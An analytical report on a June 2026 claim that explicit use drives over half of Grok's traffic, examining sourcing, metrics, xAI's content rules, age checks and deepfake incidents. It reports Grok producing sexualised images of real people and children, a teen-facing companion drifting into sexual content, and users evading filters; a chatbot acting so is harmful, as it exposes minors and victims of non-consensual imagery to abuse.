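# The June 2026 Report That NSFW Use Makes Up Over Half of Grok's Traffic

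## What was reported, and by whom

Grok is an AI chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and his rocket company SpaceX has owned since February 2026. On 24 June 2026 The Information, a subscription technology news site, published an article about what people use Grok for, in which two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of its traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play or other "not safe for work" (NSFW) activity. Within about four days, writers in at least five languages had repeated the figure. Some also used it to explain xAI's conduct, reasoning that the company has a commercial reason not to restrict explicit material if that material brings in most of the use.

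### Grok and its owners

Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, describes Grok as a chatbot with text and voice chat, image and video generation, and AI companions. Its reviewers tested Grok through the mobile app, the Grok website and the @grok account on the social network X. When a user mentions @grok in a post, the chatbot answers in a public reply that other people can share.

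Developers can also send prompts to xAI's models from their own software through a paid programming interface. xAI charges by the token, the small unit of text that language models read and write. Its model for writing code costs less than its general-purpose model.

Pictures and video come from Grok Imagine, which has a "Spicy" mode for adult content. SpaceX listed the mode as a risk to investors, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents. The companions are animated characters that users talk to, and the best known is Ani, a sexualised anime figure. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, attributes the companions to a push for more users, during which xAI also turned to sexual material and ignored warnings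 from its own staff.

xAI makes Grok and owns X, according to a New York Times article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). SpaceX bought xAI, so one company now owns the rocket business, X and Grok, and some people call the AI part SpaceXAI. In May 2026 SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public, and it did so in June. Law, of the marketing-software firm Ahrefs, cites that filing for the figure of 117 million people using Grok's features each month. The Information's article came out within weeks of the share sale, which helps explain why so much of the coverage focused on what investors knew.

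### The article, claim by claim

Grace Kay and Theo Wayt wrote the report. Wayt had been covering Musk's AI business for some time. Wayt's *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk’s Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* described how X had laid off half of an engineering team that fought spam and illegal content.

Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, quoted the passage containing the estimate at length on 27 June. In it, Kay and Wayt first report that xAI had launched an upgraded video model the week before, and that SpaceX had promoted the popularity of its video tools ahead of the share sale. They then write that SpaceX did not mention that Grok owes much of its popularity with consumers to laxer limits on content, or that people now go there in large numbers to make porn and similar material. They make that judgement in their own voice, then support it with the two employees'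 estimate, which they introduce with the word "Indeed".

Kay and Wayt use the employees' estimate to support a point about demand for video tools, but the estimate covers Grok's "overall traffic", including role-play chats. Heavy use of the companions could push the explicit share past half even if most people making videos weren't making explicit ones. The reporters also write that explicit material "drove" the traffic, which could mean that most requests were explicit or that explicit material was the reason most people came.

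The passage identifies the two people only as "recent xAI employees". This probably means they had recently left, though it could also describe current employees. In *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, Wayt had counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who left the Grok effort after SpaceX acquired xAI. In his earlier article on the layoffs at X, Wayt credited two people "with direct knowledge of the cuts". The sentence with the estimate includes no similar phrase about how the two employees knew the figure.

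The English-language account of the claim about the coding model comes from Engadget, a technology news site, where Bell (2026), in *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think*, summarised The Information's article on 25 June. She reports that an internal xAI analysis found that a "significant proportion of requests" to the model were for "porn or nude images". Of the claims that other outlets picked up, this is the only one based on something like a measurement. However, the analysis covers only one model, and none of the coverage gives a figure for "significant". The analysis also counts requests, and a coding model ordinarily produces text, so a request for a nude image may well have produced no image.

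Users reportedly ask a coding model for pornography because it is cheaper. Bell writes that users have "apparently discovered" the cheaper route, and the Korean newspaper Herald Business writes that users "are believed" to choose the model because it costs less. Both wordings suggest a proposed explanation, not the result of a user survey. The explanation is plausible, since people who pay by the token have good reason to pick the cheaper model.

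Kay and Wayt also write that many of the most popular posts on forums for Grok users are porn. They give no source, but they hardly need one because this is their own observation and is easy to check. It is weak evidence about Grok's use as a whole, because people post pictures they want others to see and hardly ever post things like an email that Grok edited. A forum would therefore lean towards explicit content even if most requests were mundane.

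The remaining claims are about the staff and rest on accounts from inside the company. According to Bell's summary, engineers had to work out how Grok could hold sexual conversations while blocking prompts that might lead to child sexual abuse material, and found no "quick fixes". Some employees disliked being assigned to work on Ani. Others were "embarrassed and disturbed" when Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, in the January 2026 scandal.

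Herald Business reports that some staff left the company after managers assigned them to Ani instead of technical projects. Bell reports unhappiness but no resignations, so the departures are less well supported than the discontent, which was also reported separately. The Decoder, a news site about AI, relays an interview in which a former employee told The Verge that many colleagues had grown disillusioned with Grok's focus on NSFW content. At the Washington Post, Siddiqui and colleagues found two former employees who confirmed receiving a waiver that asked staff to accept work with sexual and disturbing material. These accounts don't show how large the share is, but they make it more believable that people at xAI regarded explicit use as a large part of the business, since they were complaining about it months before anyone published an estimate.

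### How the figure changed as it travelled

The earliest retelling with a clear publication time is a Portuguese article, *Chatbot de Elon Musk impulsionado por pornografia?* (Laranjeira, 2026), published just before 6 p.m. Lisbon time on 24 June. Bell followed on 25 June, and the Herald Business article *Over half of traffic to Musk's AI Grok is adult content* (Lee, 2026) appeared on 26 June. Lee dates The Information's report to Thursday, 25 June, which was already the date in Seoul when Laranjeira's article was published.

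The Serbian broadcaster B92 carried the story in *Otkriveno za šta Maskov AI služi* (2026), and Jordan Servan retold it in French on the 27th in 24matins' *Grok* (2026). Riverfront Times' *Elon Musk’s AI Runs on Porn While X Shadowbans OnlyFans Creators*, an advice column for people who sell explicit content online, opened with the figure.

| Version | Source of the figure | What is mostly NSFW |
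|---|---|---|
| The Information, in the passage that Gruber quotes | "two recent xAI employees", who "estimated" it | "overall traffic", well over half |
| Bell | two former employees | traffic, "well over half" |
| Lee | two former employees | traffic, more than half |
| B92 | a new report | Grok's total content, well over half |
| 24matins | two former employees | traffic, and later in the article requests |
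| Riverfront Times | "recent research" | traffic, half |

The change from "recent" to "former" is small and probably correct, but it makes the employees' knowledge sound less fresh and may lead readers to suspect a grudge. Lee strengthens that impression by using the word "allegations", which implies an accusation, although the employees were estimating a quantity.

Bell's opening matters more. She writes that "it turns out" NSFW activities "account for" well over half of the traffic. She names The Information and its two sources in the same sentence but omits the word "estimated", so readers are no longer warned that two people were judging a proportion. She also adds "huge volumes of requests for erotica" to the list of what the share includes. That quotation comes from the article, but not from the sentence with the estimate.

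The Riverfront Times repeats the figure as something that "recent research has revealed", but no research produced it. The internal analysis might count as research, although it covered the coding model and not Grok as a whole. The column also reduces "well over half" to "half", so it overstates the quality of the evidence and understates the claim.

Some retellings change what the figure measures. Servan switches from traffic to requests within a few lines, and B92 refers to Grok's total content. Lee's opening sentence says xAI is "drawing users largely through adult content", which is a claim about people. Later, Lee faults SpaceX for not disclosing that a substantial portion of the 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month it reported for early 2026 was adult content. That may be true, but the two employees' estimate cannot establish it because it combines images with chat.

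Other additions concern motive. According to Laranjeira's subheading, xAI is investing heavily in tools for explicit images and videos, and the Riverfront Times says the company is building such tools "on purpose". The passage Gruber quotes makes the milder claim that xAI is pushing ahead with "visual efforts" and that looser rules have made the results popular for pornography. Servan's summary says users are turning to the coding models to get around Grok's filters, but the body of the same article gives the lower price as the reason.

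Bell writes that the traffic and the coding model "would suggest" that SpaceX owes "a decent amount of xAI revenue" to porn and adult content. This is her own inference, worded as such, and it assumes that explicit use earns roughly as much as other use. The coding-model story gives some reason to doubt that, since the users in it were looking for a way to pay less. Servan repeats the inference with a "could" in the body of the French article, but the line under the headline calls explicit use a success that makes money. Gruber is more sceptical. He writes, "Maybe that's a sustainable business model," but doubts that it is what SpaceX's investors thought they were buying.

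All six retellings relied on one article. None of the writers found a third employee or saw the internal analysis, so their agreement adds no evidence to that article's reporting.

### The company's silence

Bell, Lee, Gruber, Servan and the Riverfront Times include no response from xAI, SpaceX or Musk to the estimate. The Riverfront Times quotes Musk as saying he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", but he was answering a different allegation. By early December 2026, there appears to have been no denial, no competing figure from the company and no correction from The Information.

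xAI's failure to deny the story is little evidence that it is true, because the company rarely answers reporters on any subject. When the New York Times asked about the image scandal in January, neither X nor xAI responded. The same month, ABC17 News carried a report in which journalists received only the automated email that xAI sends to all press inquiries, which reads "Legacy Media Lies".

xAI could settle the question if it wished. SpaceX's filing gives monthly totals for images and videos, so somebody there is counting, and the internal analysis of the coding model shows that staff have been able to sort at least some requests by whether they were sexual.

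## What "traffic" can mean

"Traffic" has no fixed meaning for a chatbot. The two employees could have meant the people who use Grok, the prompts they send, or the computing power it takes to answer those prompts. The explicit share can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

### The units, and who can see them

A user is a person or account that uses the service at least once in some period, usually a month. Someone who sends a single prompt in March counts the same as someone who sends thousands. A visit is one trip to a website or one opening of an app, and can contain a single prompt or two hundred. A session is nearly the same as a visit, but is defined as a run of activity that ends when the person leaves or is inactive for some time, commonly half an hour.

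Outsiders can estimate both users and visits. Similarweb, a web-analytics firm, estimates visits to each chatbot's website. Sensor Tower covers apps, and Barchart's *Why Grok Could Be a Reason to Stay Away* cites the firm's figures for Grok's monthly users and downloads. But these firms miss much of Grok's use. Similarweb's estimates leave out programming interfaces and AI built into other apps, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. That excludes developers who pay xAI by the token and people who use Grok inside X.

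A request is one prompt sent to a model. xAI can count every request because its servers receive them all, while a developer who builds Grok into an app sees only the requests from that app. Outside firms normally see none, with partial exceptions. The Next Web cites Similarweb figures on how many American ChatGPT conversations carry an ad and how often the ad appears only after the second prompt, so Similarweb can apparently see part of some people's chats. In principle, a firm could use a similar sample to estimate explicit use of Grok.

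A count of requests includes the ones that fail. If a filter blocks a prompt and the user rewords it five times before getting a picture, xAI's servers have received six requests and produced one image.

Tokens measure length. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 3 June version of its share-sale filing, defines them as "the basic units of text or images", so pictures count too. Only xAI can total them across all its products. Long chats use far more tokens than the number of messages suggests, because a model normally rereads the whole conversation before each reply. Suppose each exchange adds 200 tokens. Fifty separate questions then come to 10,000 tokens, while one role-play chat of fifty exchanges comes to 255,000. Storing the results of earlier processing reduces the computation needed for rereading, but a count of tokens processed still includes the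 reread tokens.

Traffic can mean the number of files, which are the images and videos generated. One prompt may produce several files, but a text chat produces none. Traffic can also mean computing use, which is the processor time and electricity that go into the answers. xAI can measure this use, but outsiders can only guess at it.

The last common unit is time spent, which analytics firms can estimate for a website or an app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Musk repeatedly championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent conversing with the chatbot, in meetings at xAI. An xAI employee could therefore have based an impression of Grok's use on time spent as easily as on a count of prompts.

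### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users in a given month. Eighty each visit 10 times and send 20 text questions over the month. The other 20 each visit 15 times and send 150 explicit image requests. These numbers are made up, as are the assumptions about time, cost and files in the table.

| Unit | Explicit use | All use | Explicit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 | 100 | 20% |
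| Visits | 300 | 1,100 | 27% |
| Time, if a text visit lasts 5 minutes and an explicit one 20 | 100 hours | 167 hours | 60% |
| Requests | 3,000 | 4,600 | 65% |
| Computing cost, if an image costs as much as five text answers | 15,000 | 16,600 | 90% |
| Image files, at one per request | 3,000 | 3,000 | 100% |

The explicit share is higher for requests than for visits because explicit users send 7.5 times as many requests per person as everyone else. In general, if a fraction *p* of users are explicit users and each sends *r* times as many requests as the others, the explicit share of requests is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). It passes half once *r* exceeds (1 − *p*) / *p*. A fifth of users can send most of the requests if each sends more than four times as many as the others, and a tenth can if each sends more than nine times as many. Multiples like these are easy to believe for pictures, because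 a person with a particular picture in mind may ask for dozens of variations, whereas a person who asks a factual question often stops at the first answer.

The user count is also imperfect because it depends on how much explicit use makes someone an explicit user. Suppose forty of the eighty text users each request one explicit picture. The share of users who made at least one explicit request triples, from 20% to 60%, while the explicit share of requests rises by about a third of a percentage point.

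Measuring traffic by computation raises the explicit share further, because pictures and videos usually take more computing than short text answers. Many image generators start from random noise and refine the whole picture over repeated passes. A video generator does something similar for many frames, which must also fit together, and a six-second clip at 24 frames a second has 144. If a tenth of the explicit requests in the example were for videos, each taking as much computing as 100 text answers, the explicit share of computation would rise from 90% to 96%.

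This depends on two assumptions that may not hold for Grok. One is that text costs little to generate, but SpaceX groups "reasoning, agentic, and multi-modal workloads" together as computationally intensive. In reasoning, a model works through a problem at length before it answers, and in agentic work it carries out a many-step task, such as repairing a program. A long coding job could cost more than a large batch of pictures. In the example, the explicit share of cost would drop below half if the average text request cost about twice as much as an image.

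The other is that explicit use leans more towards pictures and video than ordinary use does. If people mostly use Grok Imagine for jokes and holiday cards, counting by cost raises the share of visual material but could lower the explicit share, particularly if much explicit use is text role-play.

### SpaceX's figures for early 2026

SpaceX reported that about 117 million people used Grok's AI features in the 30 days to 31 March 2026, up from about 89 million at the end of 2025. Over the first quarter, Grok Imagine produced an average of about 10 billion images and more than 2 billion videos a month. That is roughly 85 images and 17 videos per user per month based on the March user count, or 112 images and 22 videos based on the December count. The March-based averages are somewhat low because the number of users grew during the quarter.

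Even the lower figure averages nearly three images a day for everyone who used Grok, and most of them can't be making that many. A small share of users tends to account for much of an online service's use. Suppose, for illustration, that one Grok user in twenty made 90% of the images. Those 5.9 million people would have made about 1,540 each per month, or some 50 a day, and the other 111 million would have made nine each per month. The monthly average would still be 85. In that case, the 5.9 million would determine whether most of Grok's images were explicit, and we could infer very little from that about the other users.

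The image total and the user count may not cover the same people, either. SpaceX counts as monthly active users only people with a registered account who use Grok or X through a web browser or a mobile app. This excludes people who use xAI's models only through other developers' software. If the 10 billion images include some made through such software, some of them belong to people outside the 117 million, and the real average per user is lower. SpaceX describes the total as what its image and video system "produced", which could include images from both sources.

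A "Grok user" can probably be someone who only uses Grok inside X. SpaceX starts from a combined pool of about 550 million people who use X, Grok or both, tries to remove duplicates, and then uses the source of server requests to identify those who used "Grok's AI features". A person who asks @grok about a post seems to qualify. SpaceX's definition doesn't list the features that count, so it's less clear whether lighter contact counts, such as reading a reply that Grok wrote to somebody else.

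Social Media Today took the figures to mean that only around 21% of X's users use Grok. The arithmetic is right, but the 550 million includes people who use Grok without using X, so 21% is a share of X and Grok users combined.

People who use Grok only inside X lower the averages per user. If half of the 117 million users only asked about posts, the other half would average about 171 images and 34 videos a month. Those who only ask about posts also make it less likely that explicit users are a majority, since checking a claim in a post has little to do with pornography.

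These figures all describe the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX doesn't seem to have published a newer count of users, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* still cited the first-quarter count on 11 November. The figures for images and videos may have gone out of date sooner. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that SpaceX laid off about 60 people in November, most of the team behind Grok Imagine.

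### Which reading fits the June estimate

"Traffic" fits best as a count of requests, because the estimate combines pictures and videos with role-play chats and so needs a unit they share. A count of files would leave out the chats, which produce no file, but an image prompt and a line of role-play are each a request.

The internal analysis of the coding model also suggests that "traffic" means requests, because that is what it counted, and employees who knew of it would probably use the same unit. People who choose that model for its price are probably using the programming interface, where they can send thousands of prompts without opening Grok's website. A count of visits would therefore miss the behaviour that the article singles out.

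Kay and Wayt also write, in the passage Gruber quotes, that people can reach the video models through the consumer app or "through other Grok products", so "traffic", which they qualify with "overall", probably covers several products. The word could also mean requests arriving at the servers, as engineers often use it. Tokens, computing cost or time are possible too, since an employee who watched processors fill up with video jobs might call that traffic.

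If the estimate refers to requests, SpaceX's totals allow a rough check of whether it is possible. If every image and video took one request, Grok Imagine received 12 billion requests a month, or about 103 per user. If each image prompt returned four pictures, it received about 4.5 billion, or 38 per user. Suppose three-quarters of these were explicit and nobody used Grok for sexual chat. Explicit requests would then be a majority only if the average user sent fewer than 51 requests a month outside Grok Imagine in the first case, or fewer than 19 in the second. Average use could be that low, since many people may use Grok only to ask about a post now and then.

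But if only half of the image and video requests were explicit, explicit images and videos could never exceed half of all requests, even if people sent very little text. Role-play and other sexual text would have to supply the rest. The estimate therefore requires a high share of explicit image and video requests, a lot of sexual chat, or some of each, and "well over half" requires more than a bare majority would.

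The estimate would be much more surprising if it referred to people. Over half of Grok's 117 million monthly users would be more than 58 million people. If that many used Grok mainly for explicit material, few users could be casual ones who found it on X. It is easier to believe that over half tried something explicit at least once in a month, but "traffic" would be a strange word for that.

A majority of visits would be surprising too, because people can open an app only so many times a day. If explicit users were a fifth of the total, they would have to visit, on average, more than four times as often as everyone else. In the invented example, they visit one and a half times as often. A majority of computing cost would be the least surprising, because a fairly small number of people making videos all day could account for it.

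## What counts as NSFW, and what the word hides

To make their estimate, the two employees had to decide, at least roughly, which requests were NSFW. The Information's list ends with "other" NSFW activity, which could mean almost anything sexual. The label covers whatever would be embarrassing on an office screen, so it applies to both an erotic story and a fake nude picture of a colleague.

### Seven kinds of material

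xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. Most of the rules on sexual material are in the Acceptable Use Policy that SpaceXSI (2026) put into effect on 14 August, which covers consumers, developers and businesses. The table sets them beside the law in broad terms. Laws differ a great deal between countries, and some countries ban all pornography.

| Material | Law, in broad terms | xAI's rule |
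|---|---|---|
| Pornography of invented adults | Legal for adults in most Western countries, some of which require age checks | No ban, unless local law prohibits it |
| Nudity of invented adults | Legal in most places | No ban |
| Written erotica | Legal for adults in most places | No ban |
| Sexual role-play with a chatbot | Mostly the same as erotica, though a few places have rules to protect minors | xAI offers it as a feature for adults |
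| Suggestive but clothed images | Legal if the person is invented; for real people, it depends on the place and the picture | No ban for invented adults; a ban for real people if the context is "intimate or sexual" |
| Non-consensual sexual images of real people | Illegal to share in many countries, and illegal to make in some | Banned |
| CSAM | Illegal almost everywhere, in many countries even if AI generated it | Banned, and xAI reports suspected cases to the US clearing house for such material |

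xAI permits pornography of invented adults mainly by leaving it out of the policy. The policy does ban "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", but only as an example of violating someone's privacy or right to publicity, and an invented character has neither. xAI's January 2025 policy already banned pornographic likenesses and the sexualisation of children, so both rules existed on paper a year before the January 2026 scandal. The current policy also bans "undressing or nudifying real persons".

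Lawmakers have paid particular attention to deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or videos of real people. California and Virginia banned non-consensual sexual deepfakes in 2019 and 2020, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid complaint. xAI promises the same deadline in *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026).

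xAI's restrictions on making images appear to go further than its rules on consent. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes a company statement of 23 November which describes protections meant to refuse every request for explicit images of real people. Read literally, that would stop an adult from making explicit pictures of themselves.

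### Spicy mode and the companions

Oregon, which is suing the company, describes Spicy mode as a feature that turned AI-generated images into sexualised video clips. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, explains in *Grok's "Spicy" AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* that "spicy" signals sexually explicit content in books and films.

Musk has described a milder standard. During the January scandal, he wrote that the NSFW setting should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", according to The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted*. He compared this to what R-rated films show. The entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy reports that he expected the standard to vary with local law.

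Musk's standard would exclude most of what people mean by pornography, but Grok Imagine has produced far more explicit material than it allows. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June 2026 the technology magazine WIRED found fully explicit videos of what appeared to be synthetic women undressing or taking part in sexual acts. Users had often evaded filters to make such videos, which suggests that xAI was trying to enforce some limit. If the filters had enforced Musk's standard on everyone, few of Grok's finished images would be pornographic, and the June estimate would have to be based on chat, milder pictures and failed requests.

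Fiction gets more latitude. Around the time of the scandal, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* quoted Grok's instructions, which placed "no restrictions" on fictional adult sexual content, including content with dark or violent themes.

The companions could flirt, undress to lingerie and hold sexualised conversations, according to Storyboard18's *Grok NSFW backlash reignites debate over how far AI chatbots should go*. Common Sense Media found that users could raise their "relationship" level by spending time talking to a companion and unlock clothing for it by keeping up a streak. The app also sent notifications inviting users to resume conversations, including sexual ones. These features probably increase traffic because they reward people for sending many messages, most of which needn't be explicit.

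SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) places Grok inside X under X's terms instead. X has allowed users to post consensual adult nudity and sexual behaviour if they label it and don't display it prominently. In January 2026 X announced that it had stopped the @grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). It blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such images are illegal. Gizmodo called the announcement confusing because the rules depended on whether someone tagged the account or opened the Grok tab.

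### Age limits in practice

Under the October 2026 terms, users must be at least 13 and need a parent's permission until they turn 18. The terms also include a warning that Grok may respond with "sexual situations" if users choose certain features or use suggestive language. After Spicy mode launched in 2025, a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC complained that the only barrier for minors was a pop-up asking whether they were over 18. One version of the pop-up had the birth year 2000 already selected.

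Between November 2025 and January 2026, Common Sense Media tested Grok using accounts for users aged 13 to 17. The tests covered text, voice, images, video and companions, on free and paid plans, with the app's Kids Mode on and off. The website had no age prompt, and the app had one but did not verify the answer, so a teenager who entered an adult's birth date could use the companions intended for over-18s.

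Teenagers who gave their real age got a restricted version with ordinary chat, two children's voice features and one companion, a red panda named Good Rudi. The restrictions often failed. In long conversations Good Rudi began to use the adult companions' voices and produce sexual content, and the image generator produced sexualised pictures even in Kids Mode. Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's AI assessments, called Grok "among the worst we've seen".

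The assessment gives examples but no failure rate, so it shows what teenagers could reach but not how often they did. It also describes Grok in mid-January 2026, and xAI may have improved its safeguards since. Still, if the website didn't ask for ages, xAI can't have known how much of its explicit traffic came from children, and a sexual chat with a 14-year-old would count as adult role-play.

### Four hard cases

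Suppose a novelist drafts a romance with Grok in one conversation, using thirty requests, one per chapter, and one chapter is explicit. About 3% of the requests are NSFW, but the figure is 100% if xAI labels whole conversations. xAI's policy doesn't prohibit the book.

A companion chat is harder to classify. A user might exchange fifty messages with Ani about their workday, some flirtatious but none explicit. Someone reading the messages one at a time might not mark any as NSFW, while an employee who thinks of Ani as a sexual product could reasonably count all fifty as adult role-play.

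A classifier that relies heavily on vocabulary might label a medical question about pain during sex as NSFW, though few people would. Such errors matter little if these questions are rare.

In the last case, someone edits a stranger's photograph to put her in a swimsuit. A classifier that looks for nudity would miss it, and the same picture of an invented woman would be unremarkable. But the woman in the photograph never agreed to the edit, and she is the only person harmed in any of these four cases. xAI's policy bans the edit if a swimsuit counts as an "intimate or sexual context", which probably depends on the picture. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that companies face more grey areas if they don't "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant". A service that refused all sexual material would still have to decide whether to allow the swimsuit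 edit, but it wouldn't have to tell permitted pornography from forbidden pornography.

### How the definition moves the share

In an invented sample of 1,000 requests to a chatbot, 250 are for explicit images or videos, 150 are explicit messages in stories or role-play, and 120 are for suggestive pictures of clothed people. Another 130 are ordinary messages in chats that turn sexual at some point, and 30 are questions about sexual health. The other 320 have nothing to do with sex.

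| What counts as NSFW | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit images and videos only | 250 | 25% |
| Explicit text as well | 400 | 40% |
| Suggestive images as well | 520 | 52% |
| Ordinary messages in sexual chats as well | 650 | 65% |
| Questions about sexual health as well | 680 | 68% |

The share rises from a quarter to two-thirds even though users ask for the same things. With these numbers, "well over half" would be right only if the count included suggestive pictures and whole conversations. The employees may well have had whole conversations in mind, since their list names role-play as an activity.

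Sources use different terms for Grok's images. Silverman reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made about three million "sexualized" images around the new year. IBTimes UK calls the same images "explicit", which is a narrower term. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) also uses "sexualized", and the edits it covers include putting women in bikinis. The research group AI Forensics, whose analysis Kapoor cites, used the category "minimal attire", which is easier to apply but would include an ordinary beach photograph.

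xAI must have some working definition for images, because the November statement describes classifiers that screen every prompt and check every output. Those classifiers may not measure NSFW use, though. The company describes them as a way to stop explicit images of minors and real people, and a program can do that without keeping a count of lawful pornography.

### Why the NSFW share is not a share of abuse

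Most of the material in the first table involves no real person. If 60% of Grok's requests were NSFW, abusive requests could be almost all of those or a tiny fraction, and the June estimate doesn't show which.

A service with a smaller share of NSFW requests can have a higher rate of abuse. Suppose that out of every 1,000 requests, a companion app receives 600 that are NSFW, of which three are for sexual images of real people without their consent. A photo editor receives only 50 NSFW requests, but 20 are for such images. Grok includes both kinds of product, and the January scandal came mostly from people editing other people's photographs, not from the companions.

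Refusals also complicate the comparison. Blocked prompts still count as requests, so better filters could reduce the number of abusive images while abusive requests stayed the same or rose for a time.

WIRED's June 2026 investigation shows that abuse can continue after a company restricts it. Reporters searched hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women, including a politician, made without their consent. Some were photorealistic, and some had appeared on X only days earlier. This was five months after X announced its restrictions and two months after its safety team repeated that it prohibited such deepfakes. xAI and X didn't answer WIRED's questions, but the material soon disappeared from both sites.

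The dozens among hundreds that WIRED found can't be taken as a rate for Grok as a whole, because WIRED could see only what users had made public, and Grok keeps creations private by default. The site also doesn't show when each creation was made, so some of the images may have been older than the January restrictions. That would not excuse xAI for hosting them in June, because it prohibited sharing such images no matter when they were made. Researchers told WIRED that the newer filters seemed to have reduced the number of images that undress real people, so this abuse had probably fallen but not stopped.

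At Grok's scale, even a very low rate of non-consensual sexual images means many victims. If they made up one in a million of Grok Imagine's roughly 10 billion images a month, there would be 10,000 of them a month, too few to noticeably change the NSFW share.

This also limits what the June estimate can explain about xAI's conduct. If abusive requests are a small part of explicit traffic, xAI could block them all and lose very little traffic, so the size of the total wouldn't give it much reason to tolerate them. It would have a stronger commercial reason to tolerate them if filters that caught them also blocked a lot of lawful pornography.

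## How strong the employees' estimate is as evidence

The June estimate comes without a sample, a period, a unit or a rule for deciding what is explicit, all of which a proper measurement of Grok's use would have. The phrase "well over half" may not even be the employees' own. It has no quotation marks in the passage that Gruber quotes, so the two people may have given figures such as 60% and 80%, which Kay and Wayt then summarised. Bell put the phrase in quotation marks, but she was quoting The Information.

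Because there is no method to check, readers can only judge the estimate as testimony, by considering how the two people could have known the share and why they would have talked about it.

### What two insiders could have known

The employees' estimate would be strongest if it came from a dashboard, an internal page of charts that updates as requests come in. Many employees could have seen its figures. A former employee told The Verge that xAI made many of its release decisions in an all-company group chat that included Musk (Field, 2026, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). A chart posted there would have reached almost everyone.

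Requests are easier to chart by product than by content. Suppose a chart showed that 45% of requests went to Grok Imagine and 15% to the companions. An employee who thought of both as porn products might put the NSFW share at 60%. If only two-thirds of those requests were explicit, the true figure would be 40%, plus any explicit text people sent to the ordinary chatbot.

The employees may instead have been thinking of the internal analysis of the coding model. The fact that people ask even a coding model for porn doesn't necessarily mean they ask the main model for far more, because they may have chosen the coding model for its low price.

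The employees' estimate may be an impression from their daily work, which depends heavily on the job. Suppose one request in ten is explicit, and a filter sends staff 90% of the explicit requests and, by mistake, 10% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 requests, staff would see 90 explicit ones and 90 others, so half of what they read would be explicit, five times the true share. An engineer who works on billing wouldn't see these requests and might guess too low.

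The word "estimated" suggests an impression or a rough calculation. Someone who had seen the share on a chart would probably have a specific number to give, and reporters like to print numbers. But sources sometimes ask reporters to make a figure less precise when only a few people could have leaked it.

### Whether to trust them

The two people had worked at the only company that receives every request to Grok, so they were better placed than any outsider to estimate the NSFW share. Kay and Wayt presumably knew their names and could check that they had worked there.

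The two employees' agreement strengthens the estimate only if they reached it separately. If both saw the same chart, or one heard the figure from the other, they count as one source. That is fairly likely at a company that settles so much in one group chat. We also don't know how many employees Kay and Wayt asked. Two people saying "well over half" is good evidence if the reporters asked only two, but weaker evidence if they asked ten and the others didn't know or guessed lower.

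A statement that hurts the speaker usually deserves extra weight. The estimate hurts xAI's image, which may not trouble someone who has left, but it may also have put the employees' own money at risk. Field writes that xAI's shareholders reportedly received $250 billion in new shares when SpaceX bought the company, and some of those shareholders were staff. If the two employees still held shares in June, they were making a damaging claim about a company they partly owned within weeks of its public offering. That would be a reason to think they believed the estimate, though it could still be wrong.

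Some staff also had reason to feel aggrieved. Researchers and engineers had been leaving in large numbers, and Herald Business relays that the reliance on adult content caused "internal pushback". An employee who hated working on explicit material would notice and remember it more than a colleague who didn't mind, and could unintentionally overstate its share of traffic.

The two employees' anonymity keeps readers from learning what jobs they did, which matters a great deal if their estimate was an impression from work. Their anonymity is easy to explain and doesn't suggest that they were dishonest. One of Field's sources asked for anonymity because he feared retaliation, and another described life at xAI as "shutting up and doing what Elon wants".

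### What other employees have described

Nine months before the June estimate, Business Insider (2025) published an article about the workers who trained Grok. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025), it drew on interviews with more than 30 current and former employees, twelve of whom described encountering large volumes of explicit content, including requests for AI-generated CSAM. These interviews don't show what share of Grok's use is explicit, or even what share of xAI's staff encountered such content, since reporters look for people who have something to tell.

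Some of the employees' exposure to sexual content came from Project Rabbit, which began as training for Grok's voice and shifted towards sexual prompts from users. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* reports that staff had to read semi-pornographic scripts and transcribe explicit conversations, which one former employee called "basically audio porn". If the recordings were a fair sample of what people said to Grok, the shift is evidence that voice users asked for a lot of sexual content. But once managers had assigned staff to explicit audio, they would have heard it all day even if it was rare in Grok's traffic.

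These workers seem to have heard real users, not just scripts. Tangermann reports in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that some felt they were "eavesdropping" on people who didn't know anyone was listening. One former xAI worker was shocked that "a lot of people" wanted such things. In context, this seems to have meant child abuse material, not pornography in general, and "a lot of people" can be a tiny share of a large service's users.

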